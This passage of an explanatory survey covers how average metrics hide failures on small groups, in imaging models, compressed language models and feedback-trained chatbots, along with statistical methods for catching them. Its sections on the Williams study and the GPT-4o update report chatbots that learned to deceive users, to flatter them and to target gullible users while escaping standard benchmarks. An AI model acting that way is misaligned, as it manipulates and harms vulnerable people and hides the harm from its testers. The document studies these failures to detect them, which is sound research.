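- the subset is rare;
- its labels are unreliable;
- the visual signs that distinguish it are subtle;
- the model can rely on a spurious correlate, such as a drain, that is missing from the subset.

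Unreliable training labels partly explain the joint-disease result. A radiologist's review found that only 60% of the images with degenerative disease had originally been labeled "abnormal". Training therefore taught the model that many of these images were normal.

None of this shows that performance got worse, since the chest X-ray model may never have been better at recognising a pneumothorax without a drain than it was in the test.

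Recent imaging models still have such gaps. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that chest X-ray models performed 5% worse on outpatients' scans, 3% worse for the non-White group, and 6% worse on one manufacturer's scanners than on the best manufacturer's. The scanner gap is probably due to mislabelled image files, a data problem that the average would have hidden.

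The groups that a hospital records aren't always the ones in which a model fails. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) notes that dividing chest X-rays by sex may reveal little, because the differences often come from tubes and lines in the image. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a mammography study, found that architectural distortion (a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue) raised the risk of a missed abnormality, even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor breast density had a significant association with missed abnormalities.

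### Group shifts in compressed language models

Developers compress language models by pruning, which may remove whole layers, or by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. They then usually check average accuracy or perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where a token is a word or part of one). If the result hardly changes, they treat the compressed model as equivalent to the original.

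Compression isn't training, but it makes worsening easy to check for because researchers can put the same questions to the model before and after. There is also a theoretical reason to expect uneven effects across groups, because the bound Tran and colleagues derived on the loss added by pruning applies to any small parameter change, including rounding.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with 11 compression methods. One test, WinoBias, uses sentences in which a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to and may rely on stereotypes about occupations. The bias score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotyped answer.

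The sharpest contrast came from a version of Llama 3.1 pruned so that two of every four consecutive weights were zero. The overall bias score fell by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.1 to +4.2), so it may not have changed. For the occupation "secretary", the score fell by 53.1 points (−77.7 to −14.1). The average hid this large change, but it is hard to call the change a harm because stereotyping decreased.

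An apparent harm in the other direction is much less certain. After layers were removed from a Qwen model, its bias score on another test rose by 37.5 points for questions about Down's syndrome, while its overall score fell by 1.2. The confidence interval for the rise runs from −17.3 to +74.4, which includes zero. Wu and colleagues were also looking for the worst-affected groups, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually higher than the true effect.

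The results for larger groups are more useful. After quantization to 3 bits with one method, Llama's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points on the male items of WinoBias and fell by about 4 on the female items, which left the overall score almost unchanged. Removing 15% of the model's layers instead raised the preference by about 7 points on the male items and lowered it by about 9 on the female items.

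Individual answers changed even more than group scores. Under mild compression, such as 4-bit quantization or removing 5% of the layers, 22% to 35% of a model's correct answers to factual questions became wrong, although standard measures suggested little damage. For accuracy to hold up, a similar number of wrong answers must have become right. The compressed models' confidence in the newly wrong answers also remained fairly high, with a median of about 0.4 to 0.6 under mild to moderate compression.

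### Flips between biased and unbiased answers

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, counted flips between biased and unbiased answers, whereas a flip usually means a change between a right and a wrong answer. They quantized each of 10 models in five ways and compared 5.1 million responses across 13 datasets. They always took each model's most probable answer, so the flips didn't come from random sampling.

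In cases where the aggregate bias score showed no statistically significant change, 13% to 14% of answers flipped on two multiple-choice datasets and 21% flipped on a dataset of conversations. The 21% figure is less reliable because, unlike the multiple-choice figures, it depends on another language model to judge which replies were harmful. The researchers validated that judge on similar datasets, and on some of them only 40% to 55% of the changes it reported were real.

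Most flips happened where the model had been unsure. On most datasets, answers with high uncertainty flipped 10% to 20% of the time, and answers with low uncertainty flipped less than 2% of the time. Rounding to 8 bits significantly changed about 2% of the aggregate bias measures, and the 4-bit methods changed 9% to 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

The flip rate can be high without any group being worse off, for example if the flips are scattered over all kinds of questions and half of them are improvements. Hua and colleagues therefore also counted biased answers by group on BBQ, a set of questions about people. They used questions whose text doesn't settle the answer, so the right response is that it can't be determined.

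| Models included | Biased answers about "short" people | Biased answers about "male" people |
|---|---|---|
| All quantized models | −1.1% | +1.6% |
| Quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B | −10.3% | +7% |
| Most extreme single model | −14.1% | +18.6% |

The extremes in the last row come from different models, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 0.5 billion, although the paper's introduction describes them as a range within the same model. The middle row is the fairest comparison because it covers a single model, whose results for the two groups moved about 17 points apart after quantization. This is good evidence that compression can shift groups in opposite directions, but weaker evidence about any particular group, since the averages over all models are small and a group's shift depended heavily on the model.

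### Evidence against a simple pattern

Wu and colleagues sorted factual questions by the popularity of their subjects and found that compression usually caused models to lose a larger proportion of popular facts than rare ones, even though training data contains few examples of rare facts. Accuracy was about 30 points higher on popular facts than on the rest. With 5% of the layers removed, the model failed 19.1% of the questions about rare facts that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 38% to 40% for popular and moderately popular facts.

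Heavier pruning widened the difference in proportional terms until the models lost almost everything. On a second dataset, the order of the groups was less consistent. One possible explanation is that many of the rare facts a model gets right are easy to guess, even after compression. Whatever the reason, the rarest inputs are not necessarily the worst affected.

There is also evidence that quantization often affects groups similarly. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models with seven quantization settings and examined gender, race and religion separately. Quantization changed the accuracy gap between male and female items on WinoBias by less than 3 points in most cases. It also strongly reduced the toxicity of generated text, to a similar extent for every subgroup.

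Marcuzzi and colleagues did find exceptions. When models had to choose in writing between people of different groups, stronger quantization increased the disparity between groups. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, it raised bias scores for religion in all types of model and for gender in some. Their findings therefore conflict only partly with the studies above, and the choice of groups may explain some of the conflict. They compared broad demographic groups, which give steadier estimates than single occupations or traits but would hide a change confined to one occupation or trait.

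An average that measures the wrong thing can also stay stable while hiding a failure that affects everybody. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) removed half the weights of Mistral-7B with a method called Wanda, which keeps the weights that contribute most to the model's internal signals. Perplexity rose by only 3.5%, but the share of stereotyped answers to ambiguous BBQ questions rose from 28.2% to 51.9%, well above the 33% expected from random guessing.

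That rise appeared in all five categories tested: age, gender, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Testing each category separately would therefore have added little to a single overall bias test, but perplexity showed almost no sign of the rise. The stereotype scores of the other two models hardly changed under the same method with the same share of weights removed.

### Training a chatbot to please exploitable users

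In the cases so far, the average only hid a harm that the model's developers would have preferred to avoid. Training can also reward the harm directly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' approval and some users approve of answers that are bad for them.

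They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot answers simulated users, whose opening messages another model has written.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as "thumbs up" and the lowest-rated sixteenth as "thumbs down".
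4. A training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes answers like the approved ones more likely and answers like the disapproved ones less likely.

At first, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback, meaning that harmful answers could win approval. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. Chatbots told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of things users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to sell the pharmacy's medicines, a chatbot playing a therapist called the plan "more like a temporary loan".

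Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to drink or steal, so the researchers made only some of the users in the main experiment exploitable. Each conversation began with a short profile of the user. The profiles of exploitable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings favoured encouragement. The other profiles described independent people, whose ratings favoured good advice.

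Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour and continued to treat the other 98% appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of exploitable users shrank.

The average reward makes this outcome unsurprising. Suppose the ordinary users rate the chatbot at 7 throughout, and the exploitable 2% raise their ratings from 4 to 9 once it starts to encourage them. The average goes from

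0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 4 = 6.94

to

0.98 × 7 + 0.02 × 9 = 7.04.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, making the harm worse raises the average, unlike when training neglects a group. A model that can tell the users apart can gain some extra reward from even a tiny group without giving up reward from the other.

The third training step may also have magnified the small group's influence. If the highest-rated sixteenth is drawn from a pool of all conversations, a group with 2% of the conversations could supply up to 32% of the positive examples. A company that weighted all feedback equally might see a slower effect.

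### Why standard tests missed the targeting

Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Even the chatbots trained entirely on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of the training users were exploitable, the differences from the original model disappeared. The benchmarks included no profiles like those that triggered the behaviour, so they mostly measured how the chatbots treat everyone else.

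The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In a variant with equal numbers of exploitable and ordinary users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for the exploitable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the profiles that mentioned gullibility. A tester who probed it with obviously vulnerable characters could have missed the trigger.

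The targeting was less precise when the cues were weak. In another variant, all users opened with the same text and revealed their type only later in the conversation. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with ordinary users. Harm therefore stays confined to the minority only if the model can identify them, and weak cues would spread some of it to people whom testers are more likely to notice.

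Adding ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, improved scores on the public tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

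When a judge model directly checked the kinds of conversation used in training, it could usually recognise the blatantly harmful therapy answers, but it often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings. Outsiders can't run this check because they don't have access to those conversations.

### The limits of simulated users

No real people took part in these experiments. A language model produced the ratings, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable. They also chose the 2% share of exploitable users, which is not an estimate of how common such people are. Other artificial details included a booking tool that always failed and an advice setting in which harmful choices led to pleasant experiences and better ratings.

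Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. That is a fair defence of the experiment. If a model can learn to find and exploit 2% of users, sensible feedback from most people doesn't remove the danger.

Real feedback may not be consistent enough for a model to learn from. Simulated users rate every answer according to a fixed character, whereas real users rate few answers, and for many reasons. A model may also lack a profile that reveals who is exploitable, though a chatbot with a long memory of each user would have much more information. The experiment is strong evidence that the training objective permits this failure, but weak evidence about how common it is in deployed chatbots.

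### Training on real users' reactions

Companies do train on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people can leave on messages from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a model to predict these reactions and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

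They then compared three chatbots on live traffic, with at least a million prompts each. The chatbots differed only in the weight of the Love reward.

| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The farewells arose because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished. Its average approval rose even though the conversation got worse by any ordinary standard.

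The gain was statistically clear for the higher weight but less clear for the lower one, where the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%. In absolute terms, a 28% increase on a base of 0.1% is only about 280 extra reactions per million messages, so the evidence of success came from a very small part of the traffic.

The experiment makes it more plausible that a reward built from real approval can push a chatbot away from helpfulness, as it did in the simulation, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot targets vulnerable users. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in hearts in conversations involving role-play, relationship support and companionship, where one might expect to find vulnerable people, but they did not measure what happened to those people. More hearts in those conversations could mean better support or more flattery.

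### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem on a much larger scale when it released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

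OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

The averages looked good before OpenAI released the update. Scores on the company's standard tests were generally fine, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive figures and later called that the wrong decision.

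Like the simulated failure, this one probably arose because user approval rewarded agreeable answers. But the flattery was widespread because it was part of the default personality of a product with 500 million weekly users, and by the Sunday after the release the company could see that something was wrong. A version that flattered only one user in fifty would have produced far fewer complaints, and the trial's averages would have looked much the same.

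### Which cases are worsenings

The table sorts the main cases by whether they show a worsening in the strict sense.

| Case | What the researchers or company compared | Who or what was affected | Worsening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pneumothoraces (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | Groups within one model | Patients without a drain | Not shown |
| "Secretary" items (Wu and colleagues) | Before and after pruning | One occupation | No, stereotyping fell |
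| Male WinoBias items (Wu and colleagues) | Before and after quantization | One of two groups | Yes, by about 6 points |
| "Male" BBQ items (Hua and colleagues) | Before and after quantization | One group among many | Yes, in some models |
| Stereotyped answers in Mistral-7B (Rath and Maliakkal) | Before and after pruning | All five categories | Yes, but broad |
| Exploitable users (Williams and colleagues) | Before and after training | 2% of simulated users | Yes |
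| Love reactions (Han and colleagues) | Training with and without the reward | Users in general | Not strictly, since the baseline was a parallel model |
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | New version and previous version | Users in general | Yes, but broad |

In each case, a reassuring metric gave the affected inputs little weight or measured something other than the harm, so examining it more closely would not have revealed the problem. People found the problem by reading the model's errors, comparing answers before and after a change, or grouping users by a property the metric ignored.

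The exploitable users, who exist only in simulation, are the clearest example of a concentrated failure that training itself caused. They are also the hardest case for the methods in the following sections. Training made the chatbot much worse for these users' welfare but raised their ratings, which were the training target. A developer who computed the average reward for each group separately would have seen nothing wrong in either. A later section explains why per-example gradients can also miss the harm.

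## Testing groups that are already known

The most direct way to detect whether a model has become worse on a labelled group is to test it on that group before and after a change. In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) advise developers to test each relevant subset separately, collect enough examples of it, and keep the metadata that identifies it, such as the patient's age or the type of scanner. They also advise using a test set only once, on the finished model. Before-and-after tests reuse the same examples, so a developer needs one set for monitoring and another reserved for the final test.

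### Comparing the same items before and after

When comparing an old model with a new one on a group, it is better to test both on the same items than on separate samples. An engineer can then count the answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, instead of only comparing the two accuracies. The table shows invented results for 400 items from one group.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
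|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 340 | 20 | 360 |
| Wrong before | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 346 | 54 | 400 |

Accuracy fell from 90% to 86.5%. If these figures came from two separate samples of 400, a standard test would give a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 12% probability if nothing had really changed. Most people would dismiss the fall as noise.

The flips give a clearer answer. If the change did as much good as harm, each of the 26 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 has a probability of only about 0.01. This is the idea behind McNemar's test. With b items lost and c items gained, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

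χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

which here is 13²/26 = 6.5. A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The formula is an approximation that works poorly with few flips, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25.

Pairing helps because it controls for item difficulty, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) points out. Both models get the easy items right and the hardest ones wrong, so these items reveal no difference between the models. If ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across items, pairing reduces the number of items needed by a factor of about 1/(1 − ρ). For 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median factor of 2.15 and a range of 1.33 to 5.39. Pairing is impossible if the developer saved only the averages, so it is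 worth keeping the result on every item.

McNemar's test can miss losses when gains offset them. If the new model lost 40 correct answers and gained 40 others, the statistic would be close to zero, even though the model did worse on a tenth of the group's items. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) gives the change in accuracy as 100 · (G − L)/N percentage points, where G is the number of answers gained, L the number lost and N the number of items. Different values of G and L can give the same change, so a developer who cares about the losses has to report them separately.

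### Forgetting after post-training

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after post-training, covering almost 30 combinations of model and post-training method. They used 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks, which they sorted into nine categories. They counted answers that flipped from right to wrong, which they call forgetting, separately from answers that flipped from wrong to right, which they call backward transfer. They argue that separate counts are needed because pieces of knowledge aren't interchangeable. For example, learning the name of one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another.

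Guessing complicates the count. Two models that choose at random between two answers will show 25% forgetting, though neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues therefore assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the k options. If accuracy is a before training and a′ after it, the forgetting expected from luck alone is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′),

and they subtract this from the observed share. Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right. The raw forgetting is 10%, the correction is 0.20/3 × 0.30 = 2%, and 8% remains. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

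The table shows corrected results as percentages of all items in the category. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests, and reasoning training teaches it to work through a problem before answering.

| Model and training | All: lost / gained | Culture: lost / gained | Mathematics: lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
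| Qwen 2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning training | 9.3 / 15.4 | 29.0 / 2.8 | 3.3 / 35.0 |

The first model's overall average barely changed after tuning, even though about one answer in nine went from right to wrong and the Culture category had a net loss of about 21 points. The researchers estimated that the model could correctly answer 79.1% of the Culture questions before tuning, so it lost about a third of those answers, compared with a fifth across all categories. The Culture category is narrower than its name suggests, since it contains only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

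Harmon and colleagues describe forgetting as low to moderate in most of the pipelines they tested, and lower than earlier research had suggested. Larger models usually forgot less. At the extremes, INTELLECT-2 (32 billion parameters) lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, while OpenMath2 (8 billion) lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%.

It is hard to tell how much of this is lost knowledge. OpenMath2 was built for mathematics, yet it lost 17.1% of the mathematics items and gained only 6.9%, which suggests that something other than knowledge changed. The researchers read individual answers from some of the coding models and found some buried in code and others that gave a number where the test expected a letter. They also gave the untuned models worked examples in the prompt but usually gave the tuned models only instructions, so the prompt changed along with the model.

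*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar problem. All 12 fine-tuned versions in one comparison scored about 3 points lower on common-sense questions because of the way the test elicited answers, though the drop looked like typical forgetting. Consistent results across models can't rule out a flaw in the test that affects them all.

Random sampling of answers, which Harmon and colleagues used, can also cause flips. Running the old model twice and counting how often its answers differ between runs is a control that takes little compute.

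### How many examples a group needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in a group's accuracy from 90% to 80%. The usual requirement is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each model is tested on its own independent sample, the number of group examples per model is

n = [1.96 · √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 · √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² / 0.10² ≈ 199.

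The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 from the power, and 0.85 is the mean of the two accuracies. If the group makes up 1% of the data, a random test set needs about 19,900 examples to contain 199 of its members. Detecting a smaller fall in accuracy takes many more examples, because the required number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the fall.

| Fall in the group's accuracy | Group examples per model | Random test examples per model, for a 1% group |
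|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 199 | 19,900 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 | 68,600 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,841 | 384,100 |

Pairing lowers these numbers. If the new model loses 12% of the items and gains 2%, a paired test needs about 108 items to detect the same 10-point fall. If it loses 18% and gains 8%, as it would if the two models' results were unrelated, the test needs about 202, so pairing has no advantage. Sampling the group deliberately reduces the number of examples needed by more. A developer who can identify its members in advance can collect 199 of them and skip the other 19,701 examples.

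Some failures are so serious that even one matters, but a test may not produce any. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

The bound applies to the mixture of inputs in the test. Among 3,000 random inputs without a failure, about 30 would come from a 1% group. The overall failure rate is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the group's own rate could be 10%. (Forecasting behaviours too rare to appear in any test is a matter for a later section.)

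### Testing many groups at once

If a developer runs 20 independent tests on unaffected groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Adding intersections such as "women under 25" quickly brings the number of groups into the hundreds. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of groups, but this is stricter than necessary when groups overlap, because their results tend to be correlated.

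Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a way to bound the results of all the groups simultaneously. They define a group's disparity as its mean score minus a target, such as the population average. The bounds come from the bootstrap, a method that estimates sampling error by resampling the test data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
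2. Compute how far each group's disparity in the new sample is from its disparity in the original data, and record the largest deviation across all groups.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest deviation exceeds in only 5% of the samples.
4. Use that value to set the bound for every group.

The bounds allow for the largest error in any group, so they hold for whichever group the auditor picks after seeing the results. Estimates for very small groups are so noisy that they would dominate the second step. The method therefore scales each deviation by a factor that depends on the group's size, which gives small groups wide bounds.

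The published examples measure gaps, but the same method can measure worsening. Each item's score would be its result before the change minus its result after, and the target would be zero.

Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for raising an alarm, because they regard a false alarm as less harmful than a false assurance. The standard limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. They applied it to COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, with data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups in which people who did not reoffend were labelled high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. Earlier work had found this problem among African-American defendants. Cherian and Candès found it mainly among younger African-American defendants,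 and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25.

The guarantees are exact only in large samples. In simulations with 100 or 200 test examples, bounds meant to hold for all groups in 90% of trials did so in 81% to 87%. With 1,600 examples, they did so in 88% to 91%. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) replace the resampling with a direct calculation and report more accurate coverage in a small fraction of the computing time.

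Their rule for certifying a model is harder to defend because a model passes if the test finds no statistically significant disparity, so a developer can make passing easier by collecting less data. Cherian and Candès certify a group only when the data show that its disparity is within a set tolerance, so a small sample makes certification harder. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also argues for measures that reward collecting more data, and warns that results for extremely small groups remain very uncertain.

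Comparing many versions of a model raises the same problem, since a developer who tests 50 groups on each of 10 saved versions makes 500 comparisons. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which model is better need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons.

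### Searching for the worst group when labels are costly

Sometimes inputs are plentiful but each label requires paying an expert. Four attributes with 5, 5, 2 and 6 possible values define 300 groups, so labelling 199 examples per group would require 59,700 labels. *An Efficient Framework for Monitoring Subgroup Performance of Machine Learning Systems* (Ha, 2022) proposed choosing the groups one at a time with Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the lowest or highest value of something that is expensive to measure.

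The search begins with labels for a few groups. A statistical model uses their results to predict the performance of every other group, along with its uncertainty. The search then picks the group with the greatest expected improvement, which here means the largest expected drop below the worst result so far. It gets labels for that group, updates the predictions and repeats until the labeling budget runs out. This works if similar groups have similar results, so that a bad score for young married men helps predict the score for young single men.

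In Ha's experiments, the search found the worst group after about 100 group evaluations on census data and 50 to 70 on bicycle-rental data. Random and exhaustive search needed far more on both datasets. The models were small and simple, and the search looked for the group with the worst performance, which may not be the group that a change harmed most. Picking the worst of many noisy scores also makes that group look worse than it is, so a developer should retest it on new examples.

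### Watching groups after deployment

A model can get worse for one group even if the model stays the same, because the world changes. Giobergia and de Alfaro give the example of a model that predicts income from census data. If wages rise for women under 36 in the private sector, who make up about 10% of the population, the model's accuracy for them falls sharply while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

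*Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes DriftInspector, a method that lists every combination of attributes covering at least 1% of the training data. On the census data this gave 192,099 overlapping groups. DriftInspector then compares each group's accuracy in a recent window of data with its accuracy in a reference window, and divides the difference by its estimated error. It raises an alarm if this ratio exceeds 5 for any group. The usual threshold of about 2 would give about 9,600 false alarms, because 5% of the 192,099 groups would exceed it by chance.

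To test DriftInspector, the researchers corrupted the data of randomly chosen groups, reversing labels in census data and blurring images in a set of face photographs. DriftInspector missed 14.6% of the changes in the census data, while DDM, a standard detector that monitors only overall performance, missed 25.3%. On the photographs, DriftInspector missed 1.8% and DDM missed 12.1%. False alarms were rare, at 1.6% on the census data and none on the photographs. The advantage came from small groups, because nearly all the detectors noticed changes that affected more than 10% of the data.

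Real changes may be subtler than reversed labels. A window in the census experiment held about 4,070 people, so a group at the 1% limit had about 41 members, far fewer than the 199 needed to detect a 10-point fall reliably. The method also needs a continuing supply of correct answers, which arrive within seconds for clicks on advertisements but may take years for loan repayments.

### Whether the right groups are on the list

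All these methods assume that somebody has listed the groups that matter. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) shows how a reasonable list can mislead. Its experiments are based on a real case in which a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex hadn't helped. The model was relying on chest drains and heart-monitor wires, which were more common in one sex. The gap disappeared when researchers balanced the test data for those objects.

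Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four image and text datasets. In their X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. In the training data, the clue agreed with the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. They tested ordinary models on data with the same pattern and on data in which the clue was uninformative.

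| Test data | Accuracy gap between the sexes | Accuracy gap between patients with and without a pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as in training | 11.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Clue uninformative | 5.2 points | 22.0 points |

The model performed worse for one sex, but the cause was the pacemaker, whose full effect appeared only in test data where pacemakers were not linked to the diagnosis. A developer who tested on data like the training data would conclude that sex was the main problem.

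The researchers then trained models to correct the gap, using different lists of groups. The next table gives results averaged over group DRO and resampling, which draws equally from every group. "Sex" and "pacemaker" stand for the corresponding attributes in the other datasets.

| Groups used in training | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
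| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, diagnosis and sex | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Correcting by sex did no better than correcting by random groups, and the small differences from ordinary training were within the noise. Correcting by pacemaker groups gave a clear improvement. Giving the sexes equal weight can't help, because the clue still agrees with the diagnosis within each sex. Groups that combine pacemaker and diagnosis let the training procedure give more weight to patients for whom the clue is wrong. Even with half of the pacemaker group labels corrupted, accuracy for the worse-off sex was still 74.1%.

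The experiments cover only misleading clues, which the researchers created and therefore understood. A model can also do badly on groups because they are rare or their labels are wrong, and the best list of groups may be different in those cases. The study varied the training groups and kept the test groups fixed, so it is only indirect evidence about detection. Still, it gives developers a good reason to test combinations of an attribute and the correct answer, such as patients with a pacemaker and no fluid, as well as the demographic groups in their records.

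They can do this only if the records mention the pacemaker, just as the pneumothorax study depended on a radiologist's labels for the chest drains. The next section covers ways to find such groups without labels.

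## Finding groups that nobody has labelled

When no label records which patients have a pacemaker, a developer can still use the loss on every example, the model's predictions, its internal representation of each input, and how these changed during training. Methods that use this information find hard examples easily, but it is harder to show that those examples belong together.

### The worst fraction of examples

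The simplest method is to sort the examples by loss and average the highest losses. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean loss over the worst share α of the examples. With 10,000 examples and α = 1%, it is the mean loss of the worst 100. In symbols,

CVaR(α) = max over weights q of (q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂ + … + qₙℓₙ),

where the weights add up to 1 and none exceeds 1/(αn). Because of the cap, the maximum can't put all the weight on a single example and has to spread it over the worst αn.

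CVaR is useful as a monitor because no group that makes up at least α of the examples can have a mean loss above it. A low CVaR therefore means that every group of at least that size in the data has a low mean loss, including groups nobody has thought of. A developer who also has each example's loss from before a change can instead average the largest 1% of the increases in loss. No group that makes up at least 1% of the examples can have a mean increase above that average.

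A high CVaR is much less informative. Suppose two image models each have a loss of 3.0 on their worst 100 examples and 0.1 on the other 9,900. The first model's worst examples are all photographs taken at night, while the second's are a mixture of blurred pictures, wrong labels and unusual images. CVaR is 3.0 for both, but only the first model has a failure that a developer could describe and fix.

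Liu and colleagues checked which examples end up in the fraction with the highest losses. One of their tasks is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and nearly all the training photographs show the bird against the matching background. Ordinary models do worst on waterbirds photographed on land, which make up about 1% of the training images. When the researchers trained a model to minimise CVaR at α = 20%, the worst fifth of the images at some points contained only about 20% of these birds, no more than a random fifth would. Minimising CVaR pushes down whichever losses are currently highest, so the set keeps changing. CVaR may track a group better in a model trained the ordinary way.

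Looking through the examples with the highest loss sometimes reveals a group on which a model fails. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried this on several datasets in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. Among photographs of celebrities labelled as not blond, those with the highest loss mostly showed women who had brown hair, or who had blond hair and were mislabelled. For an object detector on road scenes, the images with the highest loss showed hardly any pattern, even though the detector was weak at night.

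### Errors from a short first round of training

Liu and colleagues' own method, Just Train Twice, replaces the changing set with a fixed one:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs.
2. List the training examples that it still gets wrong.
3. Train a second model, counting each listed example many times.

The list can stand in for group labels because models tend to learn the easiest clue first, which for the birds is the background. After a short training run, a model usually relies on that clue and misclassifies the birds for which it fails. The first round has to be short or otherwise restricted, because a large network that trains for long enough fits nearly every training example and leaves the list almost empty.

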